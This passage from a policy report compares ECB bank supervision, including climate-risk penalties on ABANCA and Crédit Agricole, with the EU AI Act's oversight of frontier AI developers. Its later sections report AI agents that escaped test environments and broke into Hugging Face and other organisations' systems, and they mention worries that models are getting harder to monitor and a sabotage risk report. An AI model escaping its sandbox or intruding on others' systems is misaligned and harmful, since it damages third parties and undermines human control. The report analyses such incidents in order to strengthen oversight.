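The measures also did little to change who paid for the bank's mistakes. Shareholders bear the cost of extra capital, while Finance Magnates reports that bonuses at Credit Suisse remained high even in years when it made losses. FINMA asked for new powers to fine banks, publish its enforcement proceedings regularly, and hold senior managers to account under a special regime. Fines would also fall mostly on shareholders, but a regime that assigns each area of the bank to a named manager would put pressure on the people who can repair the controls.

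FINMA said it had gone to the limits of the law, Swissinfo reports, but it had an interest in blaming its lack of powers. According to FINMA (2024), a parliamentary inquiry later judged its enforcement lawful and mostly appropriate, and concluded that enforcement proceedings reached their limits when the bank's leaders were unwilling to cooperate. This finding supports FINMA's claim, but leaves open whether firmer use of its existing powers would have worked earlier.

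Credit Suisse's failure can't show how often add-ons repair governance. Extra capital may have delayed that failure, and banks that fixed their controls after an increase get less attention. The ECB could investigate this with its new method, which sets a separate amount of capital for governance. It could compare how quickly banks fixed similar faults, found by inspectors in the same year, with and without a higher add-on. New inspections would have to confirm the repairs, since a bank's own report would not be enough. As in the lending studies, the comparison would also have to account for how supervisors choose banks, because they are most likely to raise the add-on at those that have already refused to act.

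## Climate risk as a test with hard-to-measure risks

Since 2020 the ECB has pressed banks to manage climate risk, a risk that has so far cost most of them little. The ECB has relied mainly on deadlines and daily penalties, and hardly at all on capital requirements.

Climate change can hurt a bank in two ways. *Physical risk* is the risk of damage from floods, droughts, storms and heat, which can ruin a borrower or destroy the house securing a mortgage. *Transition risk* comes from the move to a low-carbon economy, for example when a higher carbon price leaves a cement maker unable to repay its loans. The ECB groups these with risks from damage to nature, such as the loss of clean water, under the term "climate-related and environmental risks". The bank's losses would mostly be ordinary loan losses, but their size and likelihood are hard to estimate.

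### Why the usual method fails

Economic capital rests on a one-in-a-thousand-year loss. Suppose a bank has many mortgages in one river valley, and a flood that breaks through the dyke would cost it €100 million. The capital it needs depends on how likely the flood is:

| Yearly probability of the flood | Expected loss (€m) | Economic capital (€m) | Chance of no such flood in 43 years |
|---|---|---|---|
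| 0.05% (once in 2,000 years) | 0.05 | 0 | 98% |
| 0.2% (once in 500 years) | 0.2 | 99.8 | 92% |
| 2% (once in 50 years) | 2 | 98 | 42% |

The figure jumps from zero to almost €100 million when the probability passes 0.1%, and then hardly changes. A bank with 43 years of records would most likely find no such flood in them whether the probability was 0.05% or 0.2%, so it couldn't tell from the records whether it needs the capital.

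A long record is also a poor guide if the climate is changing. According to WAM's *ECB warns extreme water scarcity could put 24% of euro area output* (2026), extreme climate-related events caused about €900 billion of direct losses in the EU between 1981 and 2023, more than a fifth of it in the last three years. Losses therefore averaged over €60 billion a year in those three years, compared with less than €18 billion a year before. A bank that used the average for the whole period, about €21 billion, would assume roughly a third of recent annual losses. However, one or two disasters can dominate a period as short as three years, and losses also grow when people build more houses near rivers.

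Transition risk has even less history, because no large economy has raised its carbon price fast enough to show what happens to banks. According to the ECB, about half of the banks in the 2025 stress test had no industry-specific internal models and relied on simple rules of thumb. These banks can't easily estimate how much more a carbon price would hurt a cement maker than a hotel.

The time horizons don't match either. Economic capital usually covers one year and a capital plan three, while a mortgage may last 25. A flood with a 1% chance each year has a 22% chance of happening at least once in 25 years. Insurers can usually raise their prices or withdraw at the next renewal, but the bank still has the loan. WAM reports that insurance covers less than a quarter of the EU's losses from natural catastrophes, and less than 5% in several countries.

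Banks and supervisors therefore use scenarios. A bank may calculate what it would lose if carbon prices rose sharply within three years, or if the world did little to cut emissions and temperatures kept rising until 2050. A scenario gives a loss but no probability, so the bank cannot put it straight into its economic-capital formula. The bank can still learn which borrowers would suffer and whether it has the data to tell.

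### From the 2020 guide to the 2022 reviews

In November 2020, the ECB published a guide on climate-related and environmental risks, with 13 expectations about strategy, governance, risk management and disclosure. Like the ICAAP guide, it was not legally binding. It presented its expectations as an interpretation of rules that already applied to all material risks.

In early 2021 the ECB asked banks to compare their practices with the guide and to write plans for closing the gaps. It published the results for 112 banks that November. No bank was close to meeting all the expectations, and the banks judged that about 90% of their practices met the expectations only partly or not at all.

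This was much franker than the capital statements of 2019, in which a third of the banks studied mentioned no weaknesses. One likely reason is that the ECB had not attached a capital figure to the answers. A bank that admitted a low starting point could also show progress later.

The ECB's 2022 climate stress test covered 104 banks. About 60% had no framework for testing themselves against climate scenarios, and only about 20% considered climate risk when granting loans. The 41 banks that projected their own losses estimated a total of about €70 billion across a three-year transition scenario, a drought and a flood. The ECB warned that this figure greatly understated the risk, partly because the exercise covered only about a third of the banks' exposures and did not include a wider recession.

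The test had no direct effect on capital. ESG Today's *ECB Fines Spanish Bank ABANCA for Not Meeting Climate Risk Expectations* says the test showed that banks needed to build climate risk into their risk management much faster. The article also says banks were still heavily exposed to high-emission industries.

Supervisors also carried out a thematic review, examining the same subject at 186 banks, 107 of them under the ECB's direct supervision. About 85% had at least basic practices in most areas, but nearly all had blind spots in identifying their risks. The ECB published examples of good practice from individual banks. In November 2022 it sent each bank it supervises directly a letter listing that bank's shortcomings and setting a series of deadlines.

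### Staged deadlines and binding decisions

Banks had to assess which climate risks were material to them by March 2023 and build these risks into their governance, strategy and risk management by December 2023. By the end of 2024 they had to include them in the ICAAP and in their stress tests. The ECB's results of the 2025 review give counts for each of these deadlines:

| Stage | What the ECB looked for | Result |
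|---|---|---|
| 2021 self-assessment | All 13 expectations | None of 112 banks close |
| 2022 thematic review | Basic practices in most areas | About 85% of 186 banks |
| March 2023 deadline | An adequate materiality assessment | 28 binding decisions, 22 of them with possible penalties |
| December 2023 deadline | Climate risk in governance, strategy and risk management | Most banks had a basic framework, nine lacked one |
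| End-2024 deadline | Climate risk in the ICAAP and stress tests | A few banks fell short, two binding decisions |
| 2025 review | Repair of faults from earlier reviews | About half of all measures complete |

The early rows describe all the banks, while the later ones mostly count those furthest behind. If each of the 28 decisions went to a different bank, about a quarter of the banks under direct supervision had failed to produce an adequate assessment more than two years after the guide appeared. The drop from 28 decisions to two suggests that the threat of penalties helped, but banks were also learning, and supervisors may have set a lower bar for the later stages. The ECB also found that gaps remained in banks' IT systems and in the indicators they use to manage the business.

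A binding decision can provide for *periodic penalty payments*, which a bank owes for each day it remains in breach after a deadline. Mondaq's *ECB Sanctions For Failure To Comply With Climate Stress Tests* describes these payments, which differ from fines for past conduct, as an incentive to end the breach. The ECB penalizes a bank for failing to deliver what a decision required, or for delivering it late. The article points out that the ECB doesn't punish a bank for a bad result in a climate stress test.

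### ABANCA and Crédit Agricole

On 1 December 2023 the ECB ordered the Spanish bank ABANCA to strengthen its assessment of which climate and environmental risks were material, with a deadline of 31 March 2024. ABANCA missed the deadline by 65 days, and on 10 November 2025 the ECB (2025) announced penalties of €187,650. Central Banking's *ECB fines Spanish bank for not complying with climate rules* describes this as the first financial penalty for breaking environmental prudential requirements.

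The French bank Crédit Agricole received a similar decision on 8 February 2024, with a deadline of 31 May. The bank was 75 days late, and the ECB (2026) announced penalties of €7,551,050 on 13 February 2026.

| | ABANCA | Crédit Agricole |
|---|---|---|
| Days late | 65 | 75 |
| Total penalty | €187,650 | €7,551,050 |
| Penalty per day | about €2,900 | about €100,700 |

The daily rate was about 35 times higher for Crédit Agricole. The ECB considers how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and the bank's daily turnover, so the difference is probably mainly due to size. The total was still less than 0.04% of the bank's annual revenue of more than €20 billion. The payments can run for at most six months, according to Jones Day's *ECB Climate-Related Enforcement* (2026). At the same daily rate, six months would have cost Crédit Agricole about €18 million.

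A daily penalty gives a bank more reason to fix a fault quickly than an add-on does. The invented bank's extra 0.10% of P2R for poor governance cost it about €2 million a year, or €5,400 a day, which is more than ABANCA paid. But the bank would normally bear that cost until the next annual review, even if it fixed the fault the following week. With a daily penalty, it would pay less the sooner it fixed the fault.

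Crédit Agricole reacted to the fine with "incomprehension", according to Space Daily's *ECB fines French bank for climate risk failures*. The bank said that climate risk was immaterial at group level, that the penalty related to only a small part of its business, and that the detail the ECB wanted had required extensive work.

The ECB penalised the bank for not assessing the risk well enough by the deadline, even though the bank may be right that the risk is small. A bank can say that a risk is immaterial if it shows how it reached that conclusion. A risk that is small for the whole group may also be large for one part of it. If 1% of a bank's loans are in flood zones, a flood may barely affect the group, but a regional subsidiary with 30% of its loans there could fail.

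The ECB announced both penalties about a year and a half after the breaches had ended. That was too late to make either bank comply sooner, though each had known since the ECB's decision that it would be charged for late days. The announcements served mainly to warn other banks. The ECB had provided for penalties in 22 decisions on materiality assessments but had announced only two penalties by February 2026, so most of the other banks probably complied in time, though some cases may still have been open.

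### Scores, provisions and capital

Climate risk has had little visible effect on capital requirements. In November 2022 the ECB said that its climate work had affected the scores of a small number of banks and, through them, their P2R. In the same review, it imposed binding qualitative requirements on more than 30 banks. The 2025 results list no separate add-on for climate. The ECB publishes no separate climate score, so outsiders can't tell how often climate findings worsened a bank's credit risk or governance score.

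The financial effect on banks may be larger through their provisions for loan losses. Banks often calculate these with models based on past defaults, then add an amount by hand for new risks that the models miss. In 2024 the ECB checked whether these additions covered risks such as geopolitical instability and climate change. Most banks had improved a lot, but a minority had severe shortcomings, and the ECB responded with measures that included specific provisioning requirements. The ECB didn't say how much of this concerned climate.

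Higher provisions reduce a bank's profit, and so its capital, without changing its required ratio. They are also based on expected losses, and a bank may be able to reasonably estimate the average loss on office buildings that need expensive insulation even if it can't estimate the worst loss in a thousand years.

Climate remains among the ECB's priorities for 2027 to 2029, as part of the first priority, resilience to geopolitical and economic shocks. According to ABC Color's *El BCE advierte a bancos que el impacto de los conflictos tardará* (2026), the ECB thinks banks still struggle to include climate in their risk management and in their *transition planning*, their plans for adapting the business to a low-carbon economy. The ECB will carry out a thematic review of these plans in 2027.

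### Britain, the EU's common rules and the United States

British supervisors started earlier, with the PRA setting out its first climate expectations for banks and insurers in 2019. In December 2025 it replaced them with a more detailed statement and gave firms six months to compare their practices with it and plan how to close the gaps. The PRA lets each firm judge which risks are material and expects more from firms that face larger risks. A British firm therefore faces much the same demand as a euro-area bank, but without a common timetable backed by announced daily penalties.

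The EBA published guidelines on environmental, social and governance (ESG) risks in January 2025. Larger banks have had to follow them since January 2026, and smaller banks must do so by 11 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *EBA Sets Its 2027 Supervisory Agenda* (2026). Banks must regularly assess which of these risks are material and look at least ten years ahead. The guidelines are based on a 2024 revision of the Capital Requirements Directive that requires banks to plan for these risks. EU lawmakers have adopted much of what the ECB first set out as non-binding expectations.

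The United States, by contrast, has withdrawn its climate guidance for large banks. In October 2023 the Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, issued climate principles for banks with more than $100 billion of assets. The OCC withdrew its support in March 2025, and all three agencies withdrew the principles that October. They argued that separate principles were unnecessary because their general standards already require banks to manage every material risk, and that the principles could distract banks from other risks.

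The American argument has some force, since a bank with mortgages in a flood zone must manage its credit risk with or without a climate guide. But euro-area banks were also subject to general rules before 2020, and in 2021 they admitted that most of their practices fell short. Whether that was a failing depends on the size of the risk, which a count of missing practices doesn't measure. If American banks continue to assess climate risk as carefully as before, that will be evidence that the specific guidance was unnecessary, at least for the largest banks.

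### Objections and replies

Critics argue that the ECB's job is to keep banks sound, not to set climate policy. They say pressure over climate risk will push banks to stop lending to legal businesses such as oil companies, a choice only elected governments should make. Jones Day lists overreach of the ECB's mandate among the possible grounds for challenging a decision, especially when a binding measure stems from non-binding guidance, but warns that the threshold for success is high. A bank can first ask the ECB's internal review board to look at the decision, or go directly to the EU's court.

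The ECB replied in an October 2025 speech that ignoring climate risk would mean ignoring a material factor in banks' soundness, whatever the political mood. This answers the objection well for materiality assessments, because a bank that finds a large risk can still charge more for the loan, ask for better collateral or accept the risk. It answers the objection less fully for transition plans, which concern the business a bank wants to do in ten years. The 2024 directive gives the ECB a stronger legal basis there.

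*The numbers are falsely precise.* An estimated loss for 2050 depends on assumptions about carbon prices, technology and government policy, and a small change in any of them can alter the result greatly. Figures can also be mistaken for forecasts. WAM reports the ECB's warning that extreme water scarcity could put up to 24% of the euro area's output at risk. That figure measures how much of the economy depends on water, not how far output would fall or how likely such a drought is.

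The ECB had used the same argument against its auditors, and its climate supervision has been fairly consistent with that argument. The ECB used scenarios mainly to find out what banks could analyse.

One objection is that the work costs too much, as in Crédit Agricole's complaint about the level of detail. The burden is heavier for a small bank, which may need to buy flood maps and energy data for a few hundred loans. The ECB has responded with an updated collection of good practices, which Regulation Tomorrow reports includes simpler methods for smaller and less exposed banks, and existing public tools that others have found useful. The dispute remains open because no published figures compare the cost of this work with the losses it might prevent.

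### Why the order mattered

The ECB first asked whether climate risk was material to each bank, and why. Supervisors could check the answer without knowing the size of the risk or having an answer of their own. They could see whether an assessment existed, whether it covered the main types of loan and whether the conclusion followed from the evidence.

Published good practice and comparisons between banks then made up for some of the missing loss data. Suppose two banks lend in the same valley, and one has checked the flood risk of every house while the other has only a regional average. A supervisor who doesn't know how likely a flood is can still ask the second bank why it hasn't checked each house. But this method is only as good as the best banks' practice. If every bank uses the same poor flood map, comparing them won't reveal the error. Banks may also copy the published examples, as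 they copied phrases from the ICAAP guide.

The ECB set deadlines next, because an instruction to "improve your assessment" is hard to enforce, while missing a deadline in a binding decision is a breach that a court can verify. If the ECB had started with a capital add-on, it would have had to defend an amount based on a scenario without a probability. Banks would have argued about the amount and had less reason to be frank.

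Almost five years passed between the guide and the first penalty. That pace may be acceptable for a risk that grows over decades, but it would be far too slow for AI systems that developers replace within months. The delay also left creditors with little extra protection, because a good materiality assessment can identify which mortgages are exposed to flooding but doesn't add capital to absorb the losses.

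## What the law asks of AI developers, set against bank supervision

Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of the most capable AI models to assess and reduce those models' risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. As in Pillar 2, the firm assesses its own risks and an official may check the result, but the law is much less specific than Pillar 2 about the official's role.

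### The duties in Article 55

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has separate rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many tasks and power products such as ChatGPT and Claude. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every company that offers such a model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

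Stricter rules apply to models with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. As the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the law presumes systemic risk if a model's training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models. The threshold works like the €30 billion in assets that brings a bank under the ECB's direct supervision. But a bank's assets appear in audited accounts, whereas the Commission largely depends on developers to report how much computing they used.

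Under Article 55, which Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces, the developer of a model with systemic risk must:

- test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, releasing or using it;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on against theft and attack.

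The article leaves the method open, as EU law does for a bank's ICAAP, but the risks differ. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. These harms fall mostly on the public, while most of the risks in an ICAAP reduce the bank's own capital first.

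### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, turns Article 55 of the EU AI Act into ten commitments in its Safety and Security chapter. Developers may show compliance in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). When the Code opened for signature in mid-2025, Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

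*Article 55* gives a presumption of conformity only to companies that follow official European technical standards, meaning that regulators assume those companies comply with the Act. Until such standards exist, a developer can use the Code to demonstrate compliance. Signing the Code does not bring the presumption, although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it does. A developer that follows neither the standards nor the Code must show the Commission that its own approach is adequate, much as a bank must when it departs from an ECB guide.

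The main document is the *Safety and Security Framework*, where the developer sets out its capability thresholds and safeguards, when it will test its models and how much risk it will accept. The Code sets no common limit on that risk. Banks at least have the Pillar 1 models as a benchmark for how cautious to be, but developers have nothing similar.

For each model, the developer must then write a *Model Report* justifying why the remaining risks are acceptable, describing the safety margins and naming the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This makes the report similar to a safety case. Naming those conditions serves the same purpose as a bank's reverse stress test, since the developer has to look for what would invalidate its own conclusion.

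Under the Code, qualified outside evaluators should also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the developer has searched for evaluators and found none. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has called outside testing an obligation under the AI Act. Article 55 requires testing but does not mention outside evaluators, so a company that has not signed the Code could dispute her reading.

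The Code also calls for developers to assign responsibility for systemic risks, with oversight by senior management where appropriate, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It calls for them to promote a healthy risk culture, which the ECB also looks for in banks.

Here is what a signatory would have to do for one model. The dates are invented.

| Date | What the developer does |
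|---|---|
| 1 March | Notifies the Commission that its model is above the threshold |
| By 29 March | Completes its framework, which the AI Office receives within five working days |
| 1 June | Releases the model and gives the AI Office the Model Report |
| 10 September | Learns that the model has caused a serious cybersecurity breach |
| By 15 September | Sends a first incident report |
| By 13 October | Sends an update |
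| 1 November | Resolves the incident |
| By 1 December | Updates the Model Report, if the model has changed and is still among its most capable |
| By 31 December | Sends the final incident report |
| By the next 1 June | Reviews whether the framework is still adequate |

The deadline for the first incident report ranges from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days for less urgent harms. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories also have to look for incidents in outside sources, such as news reports and research papers, and give users a way to report them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should make reports franker, as with the banks' climate self-assessments of 2021.

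Like the ICAAP guide, the Code gives companies a set of headings to fill in. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI systems, has published a sample framework that follows the Code. This helps a company starting from nothing but also makes copying easy.

### What the AI Office can do

The Commission's mildest power, set out in *Article 91* (Springlex's copy of the legal text), is to request the documents that a developer has to keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. If that information is not enough, the Commission can test the model, as Mondaq explains in *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

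*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how such tests work. The European Commission can demand access to source code, to the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves) and to the computers it runs on. It may ask for as much access as the developer's own staff have. It can also appoint independent experts, and it judges their independence partly by looking at any contracts they had with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

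The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests. This makes it harder for the developer to learn what the evaluators looked for and prepare its next model for the same questions. Bank inspectors can't hide their checks in this way, because a bank can see which loan files they open.

If the Commission finds a problem, it can ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. It can ask the developer to reduce a risk only if its own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold a *structured dialogue*, in which the developer can offer commitments. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, and can keep a model off the market, if it sees a likely breach and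 a risk of serious damage.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a developer with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The ECB can fine a bank a larger share, up to 10% of annual turnover.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. It has five years to impose the fine. Each new step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

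### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported the requests three days before that.)

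The European Commission sent more than 30 companies questions about copyright and training data. It sent developers of some of the most advanced models a separate set on security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. It did not approach some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

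Mätzler notes that the AI Office titled the document "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. It is less clear whether the same applies to general-purpose models. The question has not mattered so far because every company replied, Virkkunen told reporters, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

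By then the AI Office also had incidents to ask about. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic blamed a configuration mistake at a testing partner, which had left the model connected to the real internet.

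*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient. On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. According to the Commission, the panel discussed loss-of-control incidents and whether people can still monitor what models do.

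On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which ones affected Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents. But the Commission still lacked full information and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A reporting deadline is little help in that case, because the time limit starts only when the company learns of the incident.

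The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. So in these two cases it had not yet tested a model, restricted one or imposed a fine.

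This is much faster than the ECB's climate work. The AI Office also faces a kind of pressure that the ECB mostly avoids, because the companies it is questioning are American. Bloomberg notes that proceedings could worsen relations with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

### Whether the Act covers tests inside a company

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company releases a model. Constantin reports that some lawyers think this puts the summer's incidents outside the Commission's authority. Bloomberg's sources, however, think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

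The text partly supports each side. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, which would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. But the article applies to companies that offer models on the EU market. On a narrow reading, a company would have to assess development risks only for models it releases, and a model that escaped during testing and was never released would fall outside the law.

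The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so the Commission could also argue that it does not apply when an agent breaks out of a laboratory. This argument is probably weak, because lawmakers had planned trials in mind.

Bank supervision doesn't have this gap, because the ECB supervises the whole bank. If a new trading system fails during a trial and causes a loss, supervisors can ask about it even if no customer has used the system. The gap is serious for AI because a model can do damage before release, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

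### The two systems side by side

| | Euro-area banks (SREP) | Developers of systemic-risk models (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the assessment | The bank, with a statement signed by its board | The developer, with oversight by senior management |
| What the firm submits | ICAAP documents each March, plus regular standard reports | A framework, a Model Report for each model and incident reports |
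| Who reads it | A team of ECB and national supervisors for each bank | The AI Office, with advice from the Scientific Panel |
| Score | 1 to 4 for each element and for the whole bank | None |
| Comparison with similar firms | Routine, by the teams and a separate ECB unit | No regular process, though several developers got the same questions |
| Yearly cycle | Every bank, with a decision each autumn | No yearly decision, and deadlines that depend on releases and incidents |
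| Dialogue | Draft decision, meeting with the board, right to be heard | Optional dialogue, and a right to reply before a fine |
| Remedies | Measures, capital add-ons, daily penalties, loss of the licence | Requests to fix a problem, restriction or recall of the model, fines |

The Code covers most of what Pillar 2 requires of banks themselves. A developer must identify and measure its risks, decide how much risk it can accept, have outsiders check the work and hold its managers accountable for it. It must also reconsider the whole approach once a year.

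The law requires much less of the AI Office, which doesn't have to reach a conclusion about the Model Reports it receives. The ECB, by contrast, has to review every bank and decide whether to change its capital requirement, so even a bank that causes no trouble learns what its supervisors think. A developer that hears nothing can't tell whether the AI Office found its report convincing or hasn't read it.

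Part of the reason is staffing. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the campaign group Pour Demain considers the planned numbers inadequate and wants at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. But the AI Office has far fewer firms to examine than the ECB, and could perhaps read everything the largest developers send.

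A score would be harder to copy, because AI has no record of past failures to check automatic indicators against. But the ECB's scores for controls don't depend on such a record. The AI Office could likewise rate how well a developer tests its models or restricts access to their weights, without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. It could then check a year later whether the developer had improved.

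Comparing developers would take even less preparation. The August questions resembled the 2021 climate self-assessments, whose combined results the ECB published, so each bank could see where it stood. The AI Office has published nothing similar from the replies it received, and with so few developers, readers might guess which company gave which answer. The Office could still tell each developer privately when others test something that developer doesn't.

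The two systems also differ in tone. A bank talks to its supervisory team all year, and the team's formal decision comes at the end of a familiar procedure. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office wants a "constructive dialogue" with developers (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). But that dialogue is optional, and developers are guaranteed a right to reply only when the Commission is considering a fine, by which stage lawyers are likely to be writing the answers.

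Neither the Act nor the Code requires developers to wait for approval before releasing a model. Virkkunen said in October that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Under the Code, however, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. Banks also decide which loans to make, but their capital requirements rise with the risks they take, while developers face no requirement that rises with risk in this way.

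In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories argue that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission already has much of the legal power to do this. The ECB's inspectors found faulty data in banks' credit risk models, which suggests the Commission should start soon.

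### American state laws and the White House accord

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Office, and states have gone furthest in writing binding rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, and they generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

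SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about risks from a company's internal use of its own models. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. But the state gives no score and has no routine process for challenging a developer's framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion.

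New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline for incident reports, 72 hours. It also comes closer to bank supervision than any other American law on AI developers. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced a new oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office is to assess large developers and report every year. Its staff could learn from colleagues who already review firms' own risk assessments, although the law gives them no tool comparable to a capital requirement.

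Illinois will require audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own framework, which is better than just publishing the framework and relying on someone to notice a breach. But a developer with a weak framework could easily pass. Under the SREP, supervisors also ask whether the bank's own standard is good enough.

At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Banks are familiar with all three. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, but the accord would give that person no power to reject a company's assessment or require changes.

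## How good AI developers' self-assessments are, and who could check them

The AI Office has not published an evaluation of any developer's safety framework. The best public evidence on these frameworks comes from non-profit groups, which have no legal powers and mostly grade what companies choose to publish.

### Ratings of published frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, rated the safety frameworks of twelve companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Two researchers initially scored each framework on 65 criteria taken from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and two others checked the scores for consistency. Scores ranged from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary) on each criterion. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%.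 The median was 18%.

They also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion. Suppose one company scores 60% on the first of two criteria and 0% on the second, and another does the reverse. Each averages 30%, but a company that borrowed from both would score 60%. Developers could therefore make much of the improvement open to them by adopting each other's commitments.

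All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. They used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure it. Almost none committed to looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and seven said nothing about internal audit. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, so the industry's standards could fall without any company breaking its own rules.

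The scores don't show whether a commitment is sensible or whether the company keeps it. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual report. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

A newer assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), graded nine companies in July 2026 on their safety practices, including their frameworks. A panel of seven experts gave the grades, and each decided how much weight to give the different indicators. Five companies appear in both assessments:

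| Company | Framework score, SaferAI (2025) | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The similar rankings are weaker evidence than they look, because the Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. The grades also depend on more than the documents. Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and DeepSeek are all Chinese developers with no published framework, but the first two got a D- and DeepSeek got an F. The Institute says the D- grades largely reflect Chinese regulation.

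Between the two assessments, several companies rewrote their frameworks. The Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models come close to a danger threshold. It also says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

### Outside reviews of risk reports

Besides their frameworks, some companies write reports on the risks of particular models, and Anthropic has let the non-profit METR read several of these in full.

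The first, in 2025, covered the risk that a model would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* put this risk at very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and presented the exercise as practice for duties Anthropic might later have under its own policy. METR read an unredacted draft and agreed with the conclusion, as it explained in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

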